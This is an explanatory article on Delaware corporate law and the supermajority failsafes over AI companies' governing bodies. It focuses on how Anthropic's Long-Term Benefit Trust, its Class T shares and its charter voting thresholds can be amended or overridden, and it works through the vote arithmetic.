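# Supermajority votes and failsafe clauses over the trusts and boards that govern AI companies

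## How a company makes a rule hard to change

Some AI companies let a body that is not run for profit choose some or all of their directors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this power to a trust. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation holds it. A mission guardian is a trust, foundation or independent board like these, with a duty to a company's public purpose and some power over its board.

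A guardian, such as a trust or board, keeps its power only while the rules that grant it stay in place. If the owners could remove it by a simple vote, it would depend on their continued approval, but if nobody could ever remove it, the company would have no remedy against a guardian that went wrong. Anthropic chose a middle course by adding a failsafe, or override, which lets others change or end the guardian's powers without its consent. A failsafe usually requires a supermajority, which is a set share of votes above one half, such as two-thirds or 85%. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law limits what such rules can do.

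### Charter, bylaws and share classes

A Delaware corporation has two governing documents, the charter and the bylaws. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is a public filing that creates the company's classes of shares and sets their voting rights. The bylaws hold more routine rules, may not contradict the charter, and are much easier to change. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, stockholders can always amend the bylaws, and a charter may give directors that power too.

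Section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out two steps for changing the charter. The board first adopts a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of all the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, so where a guardian has chosen most of the directors, its choices control whether an amendment reaches a vote. This does not give the guardian a veto, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders and may disagree with whoever elected them.

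Under the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter gives it more or fewer. A charter can create shares with ten votes each, shares with none, or shares used mainly to elect certain directors. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave shares of the last kind to the bodies that oversee them.

An amendment may have to pass both a general vote, in which all the voting shares count together, and a class vote, in which the holders of one class vote separately and can block it. Section 242(b)(2) gives a class its own vote whenever an amendment would worsen the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares, even if the charter gives that class no vote. The Delaware courts read those words narrowly in a 2024 ruling on Fox Corporation, which had amended its charter to shield its officers from some damages claims. Holders of Fox's largely non-voting Class A shares wanted a class vote,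 but they lost because the right to sue officers was not a special right of Class A. A right to elect directors that belongs to one class alone is much more clearly a special right.

So a guardian that holds all of such a class has, by default, a veto over any amendment that would take away its directors. Anyone who wants a failsafe has to write one into the charter. Section 102(d) lets a charter term depend on outside events, including a decision by "any person or body", as long as the charter spells out how those events affect the term. In principle, then, a charter can create a right to elect directors that ends automatically once enough of the other stockholders vote to end it.

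### Raising the threshold and locking it

Section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action. The same requirement may be invalid if it appears only in the bylaws. Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017) describe *Frechter v. Zier*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down a bylaw requiring two-thirds of the voting stock to remove directors, because the statute lets a majority remove them and a bylaw alone could not raise that threshold. A guardian that relies on a supermajority rule in the bylaws may therefore have no protection.

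Under Section 242(b)(4), stockholders can alter or repeal a charter clause that requires a greater vote than the statute does only by that same greater vote. Suppose a charter requires an 85% vote to end a guardian's powers, and owners with 60% of the votes want to end them. Without this rule, those owners could amend the charter to lower the threshold to 50%, then vote the guardian out. Under the rule, they need 85% for both steps.

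A supermajority rule that covers only amendments can sometimes be avoided through another transaction with the same result, as happened at The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. Its charter required two-thirds of the voting power to change certain provisions. In 2024 its board proposed to convert the company into a Nevada corporation, which by statute requires only a majority of the outstanding voting shares. The chief executive controlled about 49%. A stockholder argued that the conversion would in effect rewrite the protected provisions and so needed two-thirds, but Vice Chancellor Fioravanti ruled for the company. Careful drafters therefore name mergers and conversions in the clause as well as amendments.

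### The arithmetic of a veto

Every supermajority rule creates a blocking minority, the smallest group of votes that can stop a proposal from reaching its threshold. If the threshold is T, any holder with more than 1 − T of the votes can block. At an 85% threshold, a holder needs just over 15% for a veto, because the others can still reach 85% if it holds exactly 15%.

| Threshold | Share of votes that blocks |
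|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50% |
| Two-thirds | just over 33.3% |
| 75% | just over 25% |
| 85% | just over 15% |
| 90% | just over 10% |

Raising the threshold for a change from 75% to 85% of the votes cuts the share needed to block it from about 25% to about 15%. Whether this helps a guardian depends on who holds the blocking share. A founder with 16% who supports the guardian can keep it in place against every other owner. If the same threshold applies to changes in the guardian's favour, a founder with 16% who dislikes the guardian can block those changes.

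A shareholder can also lose a veto without anyone voting to remove it. If a company has 100 votes and a threshold of 85%, a loyal shareholder with 16 votes can block a change. If the company then issues 10 new voting shares to somebody else, the loyal shareholder has 16 votes out of 110, or 14.5%, and the other shareholders have enough votes to pass the change.

The effect of a voting threshold depends on what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company has 1,000 voting shares and a proposal needs 85% to pass. Holders of 800 shares attend the meeting, in person or by proxy. They cast 595 votes for the proposal and 105 against, and the holders of the other 100 shares abstain.

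| Base | Calculation | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 595 of 700 | 85% | passes |
| Shares present | 595 of 800 | 74.4% | fails |
| Shares outstanding | 595 of 1,000 | 59.5% | fails |

When the base is outstanding shares, absence counts as a vote against. This proposal could not have passed on that base even if everyone at the meeting had backed it, because only 80% of the shares were represented. If the base is votes cast, absent shareholders no longer help to block a proposal, but a smaller group of active opponents can block it. Here, 106 votes against, or 10.6% of the company's shares, would have been enough.

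Delaware law uses all three bases for counting votes. Charter amendments normally require a majority of outstanding shares. For most ordinary business, the default in the Delaware Code's *Quorum and required vote* is a majority of the shares present. Since 2023, listed companies have been able to change their number of authorised shares by a majority of votes cast, unless the charter expressly requires more. A stockholder then sued in Delaware over whether a company could still count only votes cast when its charter referred to a majority of "all of the outstanding shares". The legislature has since provided that, from August 1, 2026, a general clause allowing a majority of the stock to change the number of shares does not count as an express requirement unless it states that the company opts out of the easier rule. The easier rule does not cover amendments that strip a guardian of its powers,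 but it does help a listed company create new shares that can dilute a blocking minority.

Non-voting stock also changes how large a stake is needed to block an amendment. If 400 of a company's 1,000 shares have no vote, an 85% threshold applies to the other 600, and 91 voting shares, or 9.1% of the company, are enough to block. An investor with 300 non-voting shares owns more than three times as much but cannot vote unless the amendment triggers a class vote.

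### The public benefit corporation and its falling threshold

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest win such a case if at least one person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. The people the public benefit is meant to serve have no right of their own to sue, which leaves an obvious role for a guardian.

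A company can also give up PBC status, and the vote required to do so has become easier to win over time. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, a company needed two-thirds of each class of stock, voting or non-voting, to leave it, as Mondaq's *Delaware Enacts Benefit Corporation Legislation* reported at the time. Accounts of this history often start from 90%, but that was the share of each class that the 2013 law, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, required for a company to become a PBC.

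| Period | To become a PBC | To stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% of each class, voting or non-voting | two-thirds of each class, voting or non-voting |
| 2015 to July 2020 | two-thirds of the stock with a vote | two-thirds of the stock with a vote |
| Since July 2020 | majority of the stock with a vote | majority of the stock with a vote |

The law firm Wilson Sonsini described the 2015 change as lowering a barrier for companies that wanted to become public benefit corporations (PBCs). For companies that wanted to stop being PBCs, the required vote stayed at two-thirds, but non-voting shares no longer counted, as the 2019 text of the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows. In the company with 600 voting and 400 non-voting shares, holders of 134 non-voting shares could keep it a PBC before the change, because the other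 266 fell just short of two-thirds of their class, but afterwards even all 400 together could not. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reported that on July 16, 2020, the governor signed a law removing the two-thirds requirement both for becoming a PBC and for ceasing to be one. The ordinary majority of section 242 now applies, so 301 of the 600 voting shares are enough.

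Companies that had relied on the statute alone lost their protection when the legislature changed it. A charter may still set a higher voting threshold, and under section 242(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law, that threshold can then be changed only by the same higher vote.

### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

A trust is one way to hold the guardian's shares. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees fail in their duties. Under older common law, courts would not uphold a trust without such people, because nobody could enforce it. Charitable trusts were the exception because the state attorney general enforces them, as the trust bank Northern Trust explains in its guide to Delaware trusts.

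Delaware dropped that restriction. Section 3556, in the Delaware Code's *Decedents' Estates and Fiduciary Relations* (2026), upholds a trust for any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment". Lawyers call this a purpose trust, and it can last indefinitely. In place of beneficiaries, it has an enforcer, whose job is to see that the trustees keep to the purpose. The enforcer is named in the trust document or, failing that, appointed by the Court of Chancery. Amendments in 2025 set out the enforcer's role in more detail and allowed a trust document to give one person the exclusive right to sue.

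The rules for amending a trust differ from those for a charter. The Delaware Code's *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025) requires, by default, written agreement or written non-objection from everyone who set up the trust, all its fiduciaries and all its beneficiaries. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so every serving enforcer must agree instead. But the trust document can rule out this method, and under the Delaware Code's *Effect of provisions of instrument* (2025) its terms override most general trust law. The drafter can give the power to amend the trust to almost anyone, including the company's stockholders. Courts have much less freedom, and a judge may not change the trust's purpose unless that purpose has become unlawful or the trust no longer serves any recognised purpose.

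A trust that holds voting shares in a company to guard its rules depends on two documents. The company's charter sets what the shares can do, and the trust document sets who the trustees are, how they choose their successors and what purpose they serve. An opponent can change the charter to strip the shares of their votes, or change the trust document to replace the trustees who cast them. An 85% vote requirement in the charter therefore protects very little if the company's directors can rewrite the trust document by themselves.

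Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that, as Anthropic's outside counsel, they applied the same amendment routes to the trust document, the charter and the main agreements between the company and the trust. A charter amendment still needs a board resolution first, but a trust document can be amended without one.

### Four kinds of protection

A supermajority threshold's strength depends on who owns the shares. An 85% threshold is hard to meet when a company has many owners who disagree, but it gives no protection once a few allies together hold 85% of the votes, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

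If a change requires the guardian's own consent, shareholders cannot outvote its refusal, however many shares they hold. A charter can require this consent through a class vote, and a trust can do something similar by requiring an enforcer's agreement. But whoever can appoint or remove the guardian's members may be able to obtain the consent, and if the guardian itself goes wrong, the owners cannot override it.

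Requiring approval from an outside authority, such as a court or an attorney general who supervises a charity, takes the decision away from everyone inside the company. Owners cannot gain a larger say in an attorney general's decision by buying more shares. But officials have other cases and limited staff, and their successors may disagree with them.

A required delay or advance notice does not stop a decision by itself, so its value depends on what the trustees can do in the meantime. Anthropic's charter, according to Morley and colleagues, entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. Trustees who can replace directors before a deal closes get real leverage from a few weeks' warning, but trustees without that power can mostly just object in public.

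## Anthropic's 2023 trust and its three routes to amendment

In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the directors. Anthropic had written an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for a 2021 funding round. That committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to look for suitable members and have the legal design tested for weaknesses. Morley and colleagues drafted the final arrangement with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the firm Ethical Compass Advisors.

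Anthropic was already a PBC, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so nobody who spoke for the public could hold the board to its public purpose. Anthropic argued that this gap matters more in AI than in most industries. Customers, workers and suppliers negotiate with a company and can refuse bad terms, while a person harmed by a misused AI system may never have dealt with its developer. Anthropic thought that AI's externalities, meaning its effects on such outsiders, could be larger than any before, and that the law had not caught up with them. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", which votes for directors but has no interest in the share price.

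Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with rare cases rather than ordinary commercial decisions. For example, they might make sure that executives have a reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks even when skipping the check could get it to market first.

### The trustees and their shares

The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which Anthropic added to its charter at the end of its 2023 Series C funding round. Only the Trust may hold these shares, which carry the right to elect and remove certain directors. They had very little financial value from the start, and they have no economic rights in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock market listing.

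The rules that Anthropic calls "protective provisions" entitle the trustees only to advance notice of major steps. In venture investing, the term usually means a right of veto.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity group Effective Ventures US. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, but they make the decision. Each term lasts one year so that trustees regularly review one another. A sixth trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has a few administrative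 powers so that Delaware law and courts apply.

The trustees can request any information or resources they reasonably need for their work. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid an effort clearly out of proportion to its benefit to the Trust.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, it stated that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. That rules out one kind of conflict of interest while a trustee serves, but it does not stop a trustee from joining the company afterwards. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. By October,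 Shah was the only original trustee still serving. Bernanke, the security policy expert Richard Fontaine and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs held three other seats, and Cuéllar's was vacant.

The trustees' legal duty covers more than safety. Like the directors, they must ensure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people it affects.

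### From one director to a majority

Morley and colleagues described a board of five on which the Trust would elect one director at first, then two, then three. Each increase would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, by 2027, even if fundraising stalled. Anthropic said it was going slowly because it wanted room to correct an untried structure, and because it suspected that young companies work best with few people involved in their governance, while checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow.

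The steps came sooner than the deadline required. According to a 2024 press report, the Trust gained the right to fill a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November. The report is quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The trustees were slower to use these rights. Their first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, joined in 2024, although the news site Vox had reported that the Trust would make an appointment in autumn 2023. Anthropic did not announce a majority of Trust-appointed directors until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

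Part of that delay may depend on how one counts. Stein-Perlman believes that in November 2024 the Trust gained control of the seat held by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, and that the trustees left her in it. If so, they had the power to choose a majority of the board well before they had picked three directors.

A vacancy can also leave the Trust without a majority in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the board had seven seats in October 2026, four of them the Trust's. Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

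### Who must agree to a change

Any amendment to the charter or the Trust Agreement (the contract that governs the Trust) must follow one of three routes if it could materially alter the Trust or its rights.

| Route | Trustees | Directors | Other stockholders | When it is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees with stockholders | must agree | no consent needed | must agree | throughout |
| Trustees with directors | must agree | must agree | no consent needed | until the Trust can elect a majority of the board |
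| Stockholders alone | no consent needed | no consent needed | a supermajority must agree | throughout, with a threshold that rises |

Suppose the trustees want to serve three-year terms. In the Trust's early years, they could make this change with the agreement of either the directors or the stockholders. Now suppose the stockholders want the right to elect all the directors, and the trustees refuse. Only a supermajority of stockholders can force the change through. This stockholder-only route is the failsafe, because the other two routes give the trustees a veto.

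Morley and colleagues do not explain why the route through the directors closes, but the likely reason is that once the trustees can choose most of the board, requiring the directors' agreement is no longer much of a check on them. The trustees could elect sympathetic directors and then, with their help, give themselves longer terms or wider powers. Once the route closes, stockholders have to approve every later change.

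The cut-off depends on when the Trust gains the power to elect a majority, regardless of whether the trustees have used it. Based on the dates reported in 2024, the route through the directors would have closed that November, about seventeen months before Anthropic announced a Trust-appointed majority.

Amending the charter requires these consents in addition to the board resolution and stockholder vote that Delaware law requires, so the trustees and directors could never change it by themselves. Stockholders could not use the failsafe on the charter unless the board first proposed the amendment, and the trustees would in time choose most of that board. The Trust Agreement has no such obstacle, which makes it the more practical place for a failsafe. loops examined the charter in force in early October 2026, found no way for stockholders to override the Trust without its consent, and concluded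 that the mechanism must be in the Trust Agreement.

### Why the failsafe exists and why it gets harder to use

Anthropic called the amendment rules one of its hardest design problems. The Trust had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high. But the company also thought it "rare to get something like this right on the first try", so it wanted a way to correct faults even if the trustees refused.

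Morley and colleagues put more weight on the investors, describing the failsafe as a protection for stockholders against what the trustees might do. This reason is broader than Anthropic's, because stockholders may want protection even from a Trust that is working as designed.

If the trustees fell out and left the board without a majority for two years, removing them would fix a fault. If they instead elected directors who held back a profitable model because its safety tests looked bad, stockholders would lose money, but the Trust was set up to make such decisions possible. According to both the company and its lawyers, the same stockholder vote is enough in either case, and neither mentions stockholders having to prove that the trustees did anything wrong.

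The supermajority requirement therefore has to let stockholders replace trustees who have stopped functioning, without letting them change the Trust in a quarrel over profits. This seems to rely on almost all stockholders agreeing in the first case, and on enough of them siding with the Trust in the second to block a change. That is plausible only if the voting shares belong to people with different motives, such as founders, employees and outside investors.

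Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most adjustments with the board or the other stockholders, and did not intend the failsafe for routine changes. A high threshold gives stockholders a reason to negotiate, because they cannot easily get the votes to act alone. The trustees still have a reason to negotiate too, since they know that a large enough group of stockholders could act without them.

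The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains the right to elect more directors. Anthropic argued that by then the company would know more, so it would have less need to revise the design, and that the stakes would be higher. Morley and colleagues also cited experience, and added that a firmer commitment is needed as the technology becomes more powerful. On this view, an easy override is most useful early on, when mistakes in the design are likely and the Trust has little power to lose. It becomes more dangerous later because investors would have more money at stake in a decision to slow down, and a reckless decision would do the public more harm.

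The schedule is only loosely tied to the reasons for it. The Trust's power grew with time and fundraising, and neither measures how much anyone had learned about the Trust. A company that raises money quickly can reach the higher threshold before its trustees have faced any hard decisions. Fundraising is a better guide to the stakes, since more money usually buys more computing power and more capable models. But if the stakes rise faster than experience, the rules become hard to change while they may still have serious undiscovered faults.

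This uncertainty is also why Anthropic calls the Trust an experiment. The company said it was not yet ready to recommend the structure to others and wanted to see how it worked. Its lawyers called it "a kind of modest experiment". Few companies had tried anything similar, so there was little evidence of how such trustees would behave or investors would respond. But neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said what outcome would count as failure. If the trustees and stockholders disagree about that, the failsafe leaves the decision to a large enough group of stockholders, whose interests the Trust was created to balance.

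Anthropic has kept to this reasoning. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the company's 2026 filing also provides for the possible end of Class T, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the voters have changed, and under the new share structure the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

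### The right to enforce the Trust Agreement

As Morley and colleagues describe it, a separate clause lets the company enforce the Trust Agreement, and gives the same power to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the equity for long enough. Stein-Perlman listed this among the facts that made the Trust look weak, but admitted not knowing what it meant. The word "enforce" naturally raised the suspicion of a second override, which might let investors tell the trustees what to do without a supermajority.

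A commenter on the post explained that the clause is there because the Trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. Someone else therefore has to be able to enforce its terms, since the trustees could not sensibly enforce them against themselves.

On this reading, enforcement holds the trustees to the existing rules, while the failsafe changes them. If a trustee traded a vote on a new director for a donation to the trustee's own charity, an enforcer could ask a court to step in. But if the trustees elected cautious directors after weighing the consequences for stockholders and the public, an enforcer who merely disliked the result should lose.

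The reply explains convincingly why the clause exists, but investors could still put some pressure on the trustees. The trustees' duty includes the financial interests of stockholders, so a group of investors could claim that they had given those interests too little weight. Even a weak case takes time to defend against, and the threat of one might make trustees more cautious than their formal powers suggest. The ownership requirement limits who can bring such a case.

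The commenter was also unsure whether an enforcer could have the Trust dissolved. Delaware courts have little freedom to alter a trust's purpose while it can still be carried out, so dissolution is unlikely unless the Trust Agreement provides for it.

Another commenter guessed that the holding period was meant to deter activist investors, who might buy enough shares to reach the supermajority, replace the management with people who cared more about profit, and sell once the price had risen. But Morley and colleagues attach the holding period to the right of enforcement and mention none for the failsafe. The holding period would stop a new shareholder from suing the trustees straight away. The only protection the paper describes against a new shareholder who could gather enough votes to override the trustees is the size of the threshold.

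Anthropic's directors would normally decide whether the company sues the trustees, but the trustees elect a growing share of those directors and can remove them. A board with a majority chosen by the Trust may be reluctant to sue, so the stockholders' right to enforce the Trust's terms becomes more important as the Trust gains seats.

### A failsafe without published numbers

In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave a figure for the supermajority. Stein-Perlman objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without one. If a few investors held most of the votes, even a high threshold might be easy to reach, and the trustees might avoid a confrontation they expected to lose. Stein-Perlman accepted that someone could rightly have power over the Trust, for instance if it collapsed or acted illegitimately, but objected to the secrecy, and suspected that Anthropic was withholding the Trust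 Agreement because its terms would look weak.

A commenter suggested instead that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic might not want to remind investors of the turmoil at OpenAI, where the board had dismissed the chief executive in November 2023. Anthropic's silence is consistent with both explanations, so it is little help in deciding between them.

The worry about large investors was partly misplaced. Stein-Perlman had named Amazon and Google as the likely holders of a large block of shares, but in the 2024 press report, the Anthropic lawyer Brian Israel said that neither company owned voting shares or would count towards the supermajority. The same was true of holders of the Series B shares, many of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. This ruled out the simplest way for big technology companies to remove the Trust. It also left the decision to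 a smaller group of voters, and Stein-Perlman still wanted to know who they were.

Another commenter thought "powerless" was far too strong, and would have used it only if investors could easily overrule the Trust, for example by a simple majority. The commenter put the chance of this below 5%, since Anthropic had described a rising supermajority. The discussion turned to the American president's veto, which Congress can override with two-thirds of each house. The veto gives a president real power when Congress is divided, but little when opponents hold two-thirds of the seats and vote together.

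Anthropic made the Trust Agreement public on October 26, 2026, as one of 33 exhibits to its stock market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). For the previous three years, outsiders had to look for voting thresholds in the company's charter, which at one stage set them at 75% and 85%.

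## Anthropic's charter thresholds: 75%, 85% and a second route

Anthropic could keep the Trust Agreement private because it is a contract, but a Delaware charter is a public record that anyone can order for a fee. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices on AI Lab Watch, ordered Anthropic's charter and its earlier versions in June 2024.

Earlier that year Stein-Perlman had argued that the Trust might be powerless. The argument relied more on missing facts, above all the size of the vote needed to override the Trust, than on known faults, so the charter's percentages were a test of it.

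Stein-Perlman concluded in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that the voting thresholds were the only new information of even moderate importance. All the earlier concerns remained in some form, but finding nothing alarming was a small point in Anthropic's favour.

### Two ways to reach the threshold

The charter required a vote called the Transfer Approval Threshold for any change to its provisions on Class T, the shares through which the Trust elects directors. Stockholders could reach it with a set share of all the votes, or by a second route that required separate approval from the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock, and the holders of all other voting preferred stock. Investors in a start-up usually receive preferred stock, and Series A is normally the first large funding round. Founders and employees usually hold common stock.

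| Route | Who votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | all voting stock | at least 75% | at least 85% |
| Class-by-class | founders' voting common stock | more than half | at least 75% |
| Class-by-class | Series A preferred | more than half | at least half |
| Class-by-class | other voting preferred | more than half | at least 75% |

The class-by-class route required approval from all three groups, so any one of them could block it. Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, and the general route also excluded any votes attached to Class T. Common stock held by anyone other than a founder counted only on the general route. Both routes measured support against outstanding shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no.

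In November 2025, the Series A requirement fell from more than half to half, while every other figure rose. The drafters may not have intended any difference. It would matter only if the Series A holders split evenly, which would block a change under the earlier wording but not under the later one.

The higher thresholds began one year after the charter's Final Phase-In Date, when the Trust gained the right to elect its third director. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post quoted the definition, which set the date at May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. The date fell in November 2024, so the board must have made that determination around March 2024, the month Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment. The higher thresholds therefore began in November 2025. If fundraising had stalled, they would have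 begun in May 2028.

This schedule differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, in which the required supermajorities increase as the Trust's power phases in. Under the charter, they increased only once, a year after the phase-in was complete. From November 2024 to November 2025, the Trust could choose most of the board while the lower thresholds still applied. Stockholders therefore had a year to see how the trustees used that power before it became harder to act against them.

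### A company with 100 votes

A proposal needed to succeed on only one route, so the easier route set the real minimum, although people tend to remember the general route's 85% figure. A hypothetical company with 100 votes shows how far apart the two routes could be. Each vote carries 1% of the voting power and can be split into fractions.

| Group | Votes held | Needed until November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
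|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20 | just over 10 | 15 |
| Other common stock | 30 | none | none |
| Series A preferred | 10 | just over 5 | 5 |
| Other voting preferred | 40 | just over 20 | 30 |
| Class-by-class total | | just over 35 | 50 |
| General route total | | 75 | 85 |

From November 2025, supporters of a change in this company would need 85 votes on the general route, but could reach the threshold on the class-by-class route with 50 (15 + 5 + 30). Before then, bare majorities of the three groups came to just over 35 votes, less than half the number needed on the general route.

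Under both routes, Delaware's ordinary rule for charter amendments still requires approval from holders of a majority of all the outstanding voting stock. The 35 votes would therefore have met Anthropic's special threshold without being enough to amend the charter. Supporters would have needed about 15 more votes, from any holders of voting stock. From November 2025, the 50 votes would still fall slightly short of that majority.

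So in this example the smallest group that could amend the charter was just over 50 votes both before and after the increase, but the increase changed how those votes had to be spread. Before, supporters could do without almost half of the founders and almost half of the later investors, and make up the total with employees' shares. Afterwards they needed three-quarters of each of those two groups, however many employees agreed.

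That makes the Trust safer, but its safety would depend on disagreement within two fairly small groups, both with large financial stakes in the company, which is not what a move from 75% to 85% suggests.

The low thresholds on the class-by-class route may also be why Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's public description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to these charter terms. Anthropic had written of "sufficiently large supermajorities", but the class-by-class route required no supermajority until November 2025. Stein-Perlman suggested the description might refer to the Trust Agreement instead.

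### Who could block a change

An opponent had to block both routes to stop a proposal. In the invented company, blocking the general route required more than 25 votes until November 2025 and more than 15 afterwards. Blocking the class-by-class route required enough votes within any one of the three groups.

| Group | Could it block the 75% route? | Could it block the class-by-class route before November 2025? | Could it block the 85% route? | Could it block the class-by-class route from November 2025? |
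|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders (20) | no | yes, with 10 votes | yes | yes, with just over 5 |
| Other common stock (30) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Series A (10) | no | yes, with 5 votes | no | yes, with just over 5 |
| Other voting preferred (40) | yes | yes, with 20 votes | yes | yes, with just over 10 |

Until November 2025, only the holders of other voting preferred stock could block a change on their own. If the founders refused, the remaining 80 votes could still pass it on the general route. When the general threshold rose to 85%, those 80 votes were no longer enough, so the founders could also block a change on their own.

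Employees and other holders of common stock had 30 votes, which was always enough to block the general route, but the founders and investors could bypass them by using the class-by-class route. The Series A investors could block the class-by-class route, but everyone else could outvote them 90 to 10 on the general route.

The increase could also give a single large investor a veto. Suppose one fund holds 16 of the 40 votes in the other preferred group. Before November 2025, it could block neither route, because the other holders had enough votes for both, with 84 of 100 overall and 24 of 40 within the group. Afterwards it could block both, because 84% is below the 85% threshold and 24 of 40, or 60%, is too little for the second route.

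The increase gave small minorities of the founders more power. Anthropic has seven co-founders, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million shares. If these seven are the founders the charter refers to, and they also held equal voting shares in earlier years, four of them had to object to block the class-by-class route before November 2025. Afterwards two were enough, because two of the seven hold 28.6% of the founders' shares.

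New shares could weaken these vetoes. If the invented company sold investors another 50 votes of voting preferred stock, the founders would have 20 votes out of 150, or 13.3%. The other holders would have 86.7%, just enough to use the general route against the founders' wishes. The founders would keep their say on the class-by-class route, which measures support within their own group, but they could no longer stop a change that nearly everyone else wanted.

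Nobody outside the company could do these sums with Anthropic's real numbers. Stein-Perlman tried, and found that only some of the Series C shares carried votes, with no public way to tell which investors held them. The charter also took its definition of "Founders" from a separate Voting Agreement that Anthropic had not published. Stein-Perlman had begun by suspecting the worst, but after looking into the shareholdings tentatively described the threshold as "super reasonable". Readers could not check this conclusion because the notes behind it were rough and unpublished.

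### Three-quarters of the board

Stein-Perlman found that Article IX of the charter required approval from at least 75% of the board, in addition to the stockholders' vote, for any change to the Class T provisions or to Article IX itself.

On a board of five, a 75% threshold required four directors to agree, since 75% of five is 3.75. How much this requirement helped the Trust depended on how many of the five directors it had elected.

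| Directors elected by the Trust | Directors elected by others | Votes needed | Trust-elected directors who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | at least 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | at least 2 |

When the Trust had elected only one of the five directors, the other four could approve an amendment without that director's support. Once it had elected three, it had a strong defence against amendments, because the other two directors needed the votes of at least two of the Trust's directors. Stein-Perlman expected this to give the Trust a great deal of independence from charter amendments, but not from changes to the Trust Agreement.

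The trustees could strengthen this defence by acting quickly. Class T stock carries the right to remove directors as well as elect them, so if the trustees learned that two of their directors favoured an amendment, they could replace one before the vote. But a Trust-elected director who sincerely believed that the Trust had failed would be doing the job properly by voting to weaken it.

A vacancy in one of the Trust's three board seats could weaken the protection if the 75% applied only to directors in office. Three votes out of four would then be enough, so only one Trust-elected director would have to agree. In a comment later in 2024, Stein-Perlman complained that the Trust had left a board seat unfilled and had not replaced two trustees who had left in December and April.

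The board rule also covered only part of the charter, since Stein-Perlman listed only the Class T provisions and Article IX as needing the special votes. The company's public purpose is in Article III. Willison (2026) checked the versions Stein-Perlman had shared online and found that the 2021 charter gave the purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Anthropic later replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". If Stein-Perlman's list is complete, an ordinary board resolution and an ordinary majority of the voting stock could change the purpose again. A board with a Trust-elected majority could refuse to propose the change, so the Trust would still have some protection, but without the extra margin of the special votes.

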